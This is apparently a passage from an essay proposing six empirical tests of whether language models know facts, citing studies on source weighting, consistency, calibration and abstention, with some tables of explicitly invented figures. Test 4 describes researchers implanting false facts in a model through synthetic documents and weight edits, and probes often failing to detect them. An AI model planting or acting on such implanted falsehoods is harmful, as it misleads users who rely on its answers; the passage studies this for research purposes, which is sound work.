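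A second language model helped because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Some of the improvement may come from consulting a more capable model, since larger checkers helped most, but a smaller model from another family still raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.825 to 0.845. Optimists could cite this result because the checker is an ordinary language model, while critics could point out that adding it changes how the whole system is built.

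The main confound is mistakes in the answer key. As models improve, more of their apparent confident errors may come from questions whose official answer is wrong or outdated. Confidence ought to stay high on those questions, so people would have to recheck them. Sampling temperature also matters. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes models look more consistent than they are. At that temperature, a model that splits its probability 80 to 20 between two single-token answers would give the likelier one 15 times in a row about 40% of the time.

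### Test 2: the quality of the evidence

A model could be trained on text in which a reference book says once that an invented person studied at one university, and a gossip site says ten times that she studied at another. Its answer could match the more reliable source or the more frequent claim.

Invented people suit this test because a model can't have read about them before. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies with a birth date, university, employer and other details, none of which follows from the rest, so a model can answer only by recalling the text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continued a model's training on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, two biographies gave different universities or employers, and for the other 1,000 the biographies contained no conflict. This test would also need to attribute each claim to a source and give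 each source a track record on other invented people. It would then measure the model's confidence in the reliable source's answer.

#### A worked example with invented numbers

Assume that there are only two universities, equally likely in advance. The reference book is right 90% of the time and the gossip site 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The ten statements on the site are copies of one post, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The odds in favour of the reference book's answer are

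(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6 to 1,

which is a probability of 86%. If the ten statements instead come from ten independent sites, each right 60% of the time, the odds are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16 to 1,

or 14%. A model that matched only the frequency of the claims would give the reference book's answer 1/11, or 9%, in both cases.

The independent sites are an important control because a model that had learned always to follow the reference book would look sensible when the posts were copies but would be far too confident when they were independent. The next table shows hypothetical results that would favour each side.

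| Invented confidence in the reference book's answer | Ten copies of one post | Ten independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards for comparison** | | |
| Weighing the sources correctly | 86% | 14% |
| Matching frequency | 9% | 9% |
| **Favours knowledge in present systems** | | |
| A current model, with no special training in weighing sources | 80% | 17% |
| **Favours scale and training** | | |
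| Small ordinary model | 12% | 9% |
| Medium ordinary model | 45% | 11% |
| Large ordinary model | 81% | 15% |
| **Favours a new architecture** | | |
| Ordinary models of all three sizes | 9–10% | 9% |
| A system with a separate record of who said what, trained on the same text | 82% | 16% |

If current models failed, Paul could still say that they know facts that good and frequent sources agree on. Those facts answer most of the questions people ask about famous places.

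#### Evidence from training

Two experiments show that a model can learn which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training text always agreed with the statements under one tag and never with those under the other. The researchers then trained the model on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about these people better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag.

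The effect was small but statistically significant. It was larger in bigger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, which fits the optimists' view. However, when the researchers asked directly who each alias was, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit that view, and the researchers could not explain it.

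Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, attributed conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots to two invented news outlets. Other text showed which outlet was right about 40 of the chatbots, and GPT-3 then had to describe 20 more. The model gave the more reliable outlet's description for 92% of the new chatbots when that outlet had been right 75% of the time, and for 100% when it had been right 90% of the time. This is good evidence that models can use a source's record. However, a calibrated model should be only about 75% confident in a description from an outlet that is right 75% of the time, and the experiment measured the model's answers rather than its confidence. It also did not vary how often the outlets repeated a claim.

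A source's appearance seems to matter less than its track record. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that supported false claims. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, invented or absent, but this made little difference to whether the models accepted the claims. Making the documents consistent and direct mattered more. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the other two, because these documents all supported the same claim and gave the model no track record by which to judge their sources.

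*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines what happens when nothing in the text identifies a better source. Krestnikov trained small networks on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared among all the solutions considered. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was about 49%, and in most experiments with such rules the networks showed no preference for correct solutions.

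These results suggest that ordinary training partly filters out errors that disagree with one another, but often not errors that agree, such as any errors repeated in ten copies of a gossip post. However, this is a single-author preprint about mathematics, and training did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design.

#### Sources in the prompt

The text a model receives with a question can also contain conflicting sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favored reliable sources over unreliable ones, though reasoning models did better. Reasoning models often identified a source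 as unreliable early in their written reasoning and then relied on it anyway.

These experiments test reading rather than what a model has learned, but they share a confound with the training version, because a reliable source may also write more clearly or persuasively. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating a source's authority from the persuasiveness of its claim by varying dates and origins while keeping the candidate answers the same. It also recommends control cases in which the model should not switch answers, since a model that switches whenever it sees a new passage is only easy to persuade. Labels can also mislead. One prompt in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) attributes misleading statements to "verified records" and contrasts them with "widely repeated claims", so a model that trusts the label will give the wrong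 answer.

### Test 3: nearby cases

A researcher can test the safety condition by asking each question in many wordings and several languages, and then objecting to the answer. The researcher measures what share of the right answers remain right after every change, and how much the model's confidence shifts.

A model that kept its answers whether or not they were true would do well on these measures, so researchers also need to test whether its answers would change if the facts were different. They can't change where the Koraku-en garden is, but they can train two copies of a network on texts that differ only in where an invented person studied. This is close to the counterfactual that philosophers imagine when they ask whether a belief is sensitive to the truth, though the researchers change what the text says rather than a fact that it reports.

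Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, ran a version of the rewording test. They asked language models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings, with random sampling turned off or almost off. They measured consistency by adding up the squared shares of the different answers. If 24 wordings produced one date and 8 another, the score would be 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. The most consistent model, GPT-4 as of July 2023, averaged 70.5%, and consistency was higher for more famous people.

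GPT-4 was right in 54.4% of all its answers, but in 90.8% of the cases where it gave the same date for all 32 wordings of the question. Jacomy and Borra conclude that models can know things where luck can be excluded, but lack awareness of their own inconsistencies. Consistent answers can still be false, since another model, Falcon-7B, was perfectly consistent about 20 people and right about only one. Results from 2023 models are now weak evidence of how often leading systems fail, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

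A model's response to social pressure is harder to interpret, because changing an answer when someone disagrees can be reasonable. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims mostly kept to them through four rounds of argument with another language model, and often argued back. In most of the cases that Dies and colleagues tested, a model's less stable beliefs changed more when challenged than equally probable but more stable ones. A fair test would compare how a model responds to baseless objections and to good corrections. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model kept its answer after 90% of baseless objections. If it also kept its answer after 85% of good corrections, it would be stubborn, but if it did so after only 20%, it would be responding to reasons.

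The optimists expect robustness to spread from famous facts to obscure ones as models improve, while the critics expect it to depend on how closely a question resembles familiar text. The main confound is that rewording a question may change its meaning, and the model may read a new language badly. To check for this, researchers can put the answer in the prompt and see whether the model can find it there. If it can't, its failure to answer the reworded or translated question is weak evidence about what it knew.

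### Test 4: linked facts

The fourth test changes one fact in a model and checks whether the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact change too. Similarly, someone who learns that a garden is in Okayama rather than Kyoto should also change their mind about which train to take. The test measures the share of linked questions that the model answers in line with the new fact, and the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

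Slocum and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: instructing the model in the prompt, directly editing its weights, and training it further on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and examined its internal activity with probes.

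| Method | Consequences | Scrutiny and challenge | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly moved | The false belief often collapsed | Like a true statement on a standard probe |
| Direct edit | Mostly did not move | The false belief often collapsed | Mostly unlike a true statement |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly moved | The false belief mostly survived | Like a true statement, except for the least plausible facts |

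The direct edits fit the critics' description of a system that repeats words without connecting them. The synthetic documents are better evidence for the optimists, because they changed the data but not the type of network. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes failed on every event from after the model's original training and on three of five earlier events, but they detected most of the less plausible falsehoods.

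The model's beliefs were sometimes inconsistent even after training on the documents. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Fierro and colleagues' platypus example, in which a model held a fact but denied something that followed from it.

The main confound is that the documents may have taught the consequences directly, because they drew on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. A model could then recall that hot ovens wear out sooner instead of working it out. In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but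 worse on consequences. Varied documents might help a model connect facts, or they might just contain more of the answers. A researcher would have to remove certain consequences from every document and test the model on those to tell which explanation is right.

Success in this experiment would be evidence of belief rather than knowledge, since the implanted facts are false. It would still matter to both sides, because a model that connects false facts properly probably connects true ones similarly.

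### Test 5: using confidence

A system that knows how reliable it is should look things up when it is unsure. In the fifth test, the researcher records a model's confidence on questions it must answer, and later lets it search, abstain or stake points on the same questions. The researcher measures how well the earlier confidence predicts these decisions, then raises or lowers confidence inside the network to see whether the decisions change.

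*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment of this kind on abstention. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, and then saw them again with an option to abstain. The researchers fitted the formula

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

where σ is the same function as in Platt scaling. Suppose β₀ is 4, β₁ is −8 and difficulty has no effect. The model is then equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.5, and it abstains 69% of the time at 0.4, 31% at 0.6 and 4% at 0.9. In the real data, confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on abstention as the alternatives the researchers considered, such as the topic of the question.

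The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions on which it was confident, did the same for 25 on which it was not, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the model's activity made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. This counts strongly against the idea that models only produce words about uncertainty.

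The researchers' choice of those 50 questions introduces a confound. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so adding the difference might push the model directly towards answering without affecting any general sense of confidence. They tried to limit this by using only questions the model had answered correctly, and in a further analysis they attributed most of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. A cleaner test would derive the difference from questions with no option to abstain and check whether adding it also affects searching and betting.

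Raising the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, would also help decide between the views. A model should then abstain more often while its confidence stays the same. The optimists expect training to produce this behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, while the critics expect it only where the prompt resembles the training examples. Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid programming jobs gives some support to both views, since one model became more selective after losses but no better at choosing which jobs to take.

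### Test 6: a matched comparison

The first five tests can show what ordinary language models lack, but not whether a different design would supply it. To find out, researchers have to train systems with different architectures on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and score them all on the other tests. They should do this at several sizes, because the optimists expect the ordinary network to catch up as it grows, while the critics expect the new design to keep its lead.

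The comparison should also vary architecture and training separately, which requires at least four systems: an ordinary network and a new design, each with and without a calibration reward. If the reward helps both equally and the new design adds nothing, the optimists are right about that design. If the reward helps only the new design in unfamiliar fields, the critics have good evidence that training alone isn't enough.

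Cohen and colleagues provide an example of careful matching, although they compared training texts rather than architectures. In each pair, one model trained on text without names, but both had the same network, amount of text, tokenizer and training settings. With 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the model trained without names scored 62.7 on a fact-checking test when the search had missed the relevant passage, compared with 54.3 for the ordinary model. When the search had found the passage, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. To check that the gains didn't come from disrupting the text in some general way, the researchers also tried hiding random tokens and shuffling names, which helped only slightly.

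A comparison of architectures could use the same method, but it would be harder to make fair. An external memory gives a system access to documents while it answers, so the ordinary network would need the same documents in its training text. A system that considers many theories may use far more computation per answer, so the ordinary network should have time to reason at length. The most serious confound is that engineers have spent years improving the usual type of network, so a better design might perform worse only because nobody has tuned it yet. Researchers can reduce this confound by giving each design the same tuning budget and checking whether the gap narrows or widens as the systems get larger.

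### What no test can settle

Suppose a system passes all six tests, and 97% of what it asserts about the locations of cities is true. Someone could still ask whether 97% is reliable enough for knowledge. Users can consider how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether to check an answer, but that doesn't set a standard for knowing. The lottery example suggests that no percentage short of certainty is enough by itself.

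The tests also cannot establish whether knowledge requires understanding. They can show that a model works out the consequences of a fact and uses them in new tasks, which some people would call understanding. Goddu and colleagues would want the system to have its own purposes and to learn about causes by acting, and Hila would want it to justify its claims with reasons. More data could show whether a system meets one of these requirements, but not whether it must meet that requirement to know something.

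Researchers could also disagree about what counts as part of the knower. A system might pass the test of evidence only because a separate program records its sources. Cabitza and Colombo could say that the whole arrangement deserves trust without calling any part of it a knower. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who want belief, checking and revision to happen inside a single system, would have to decide whether the program is part of that system, and the test scores would not settle this because they would be the same in either case.
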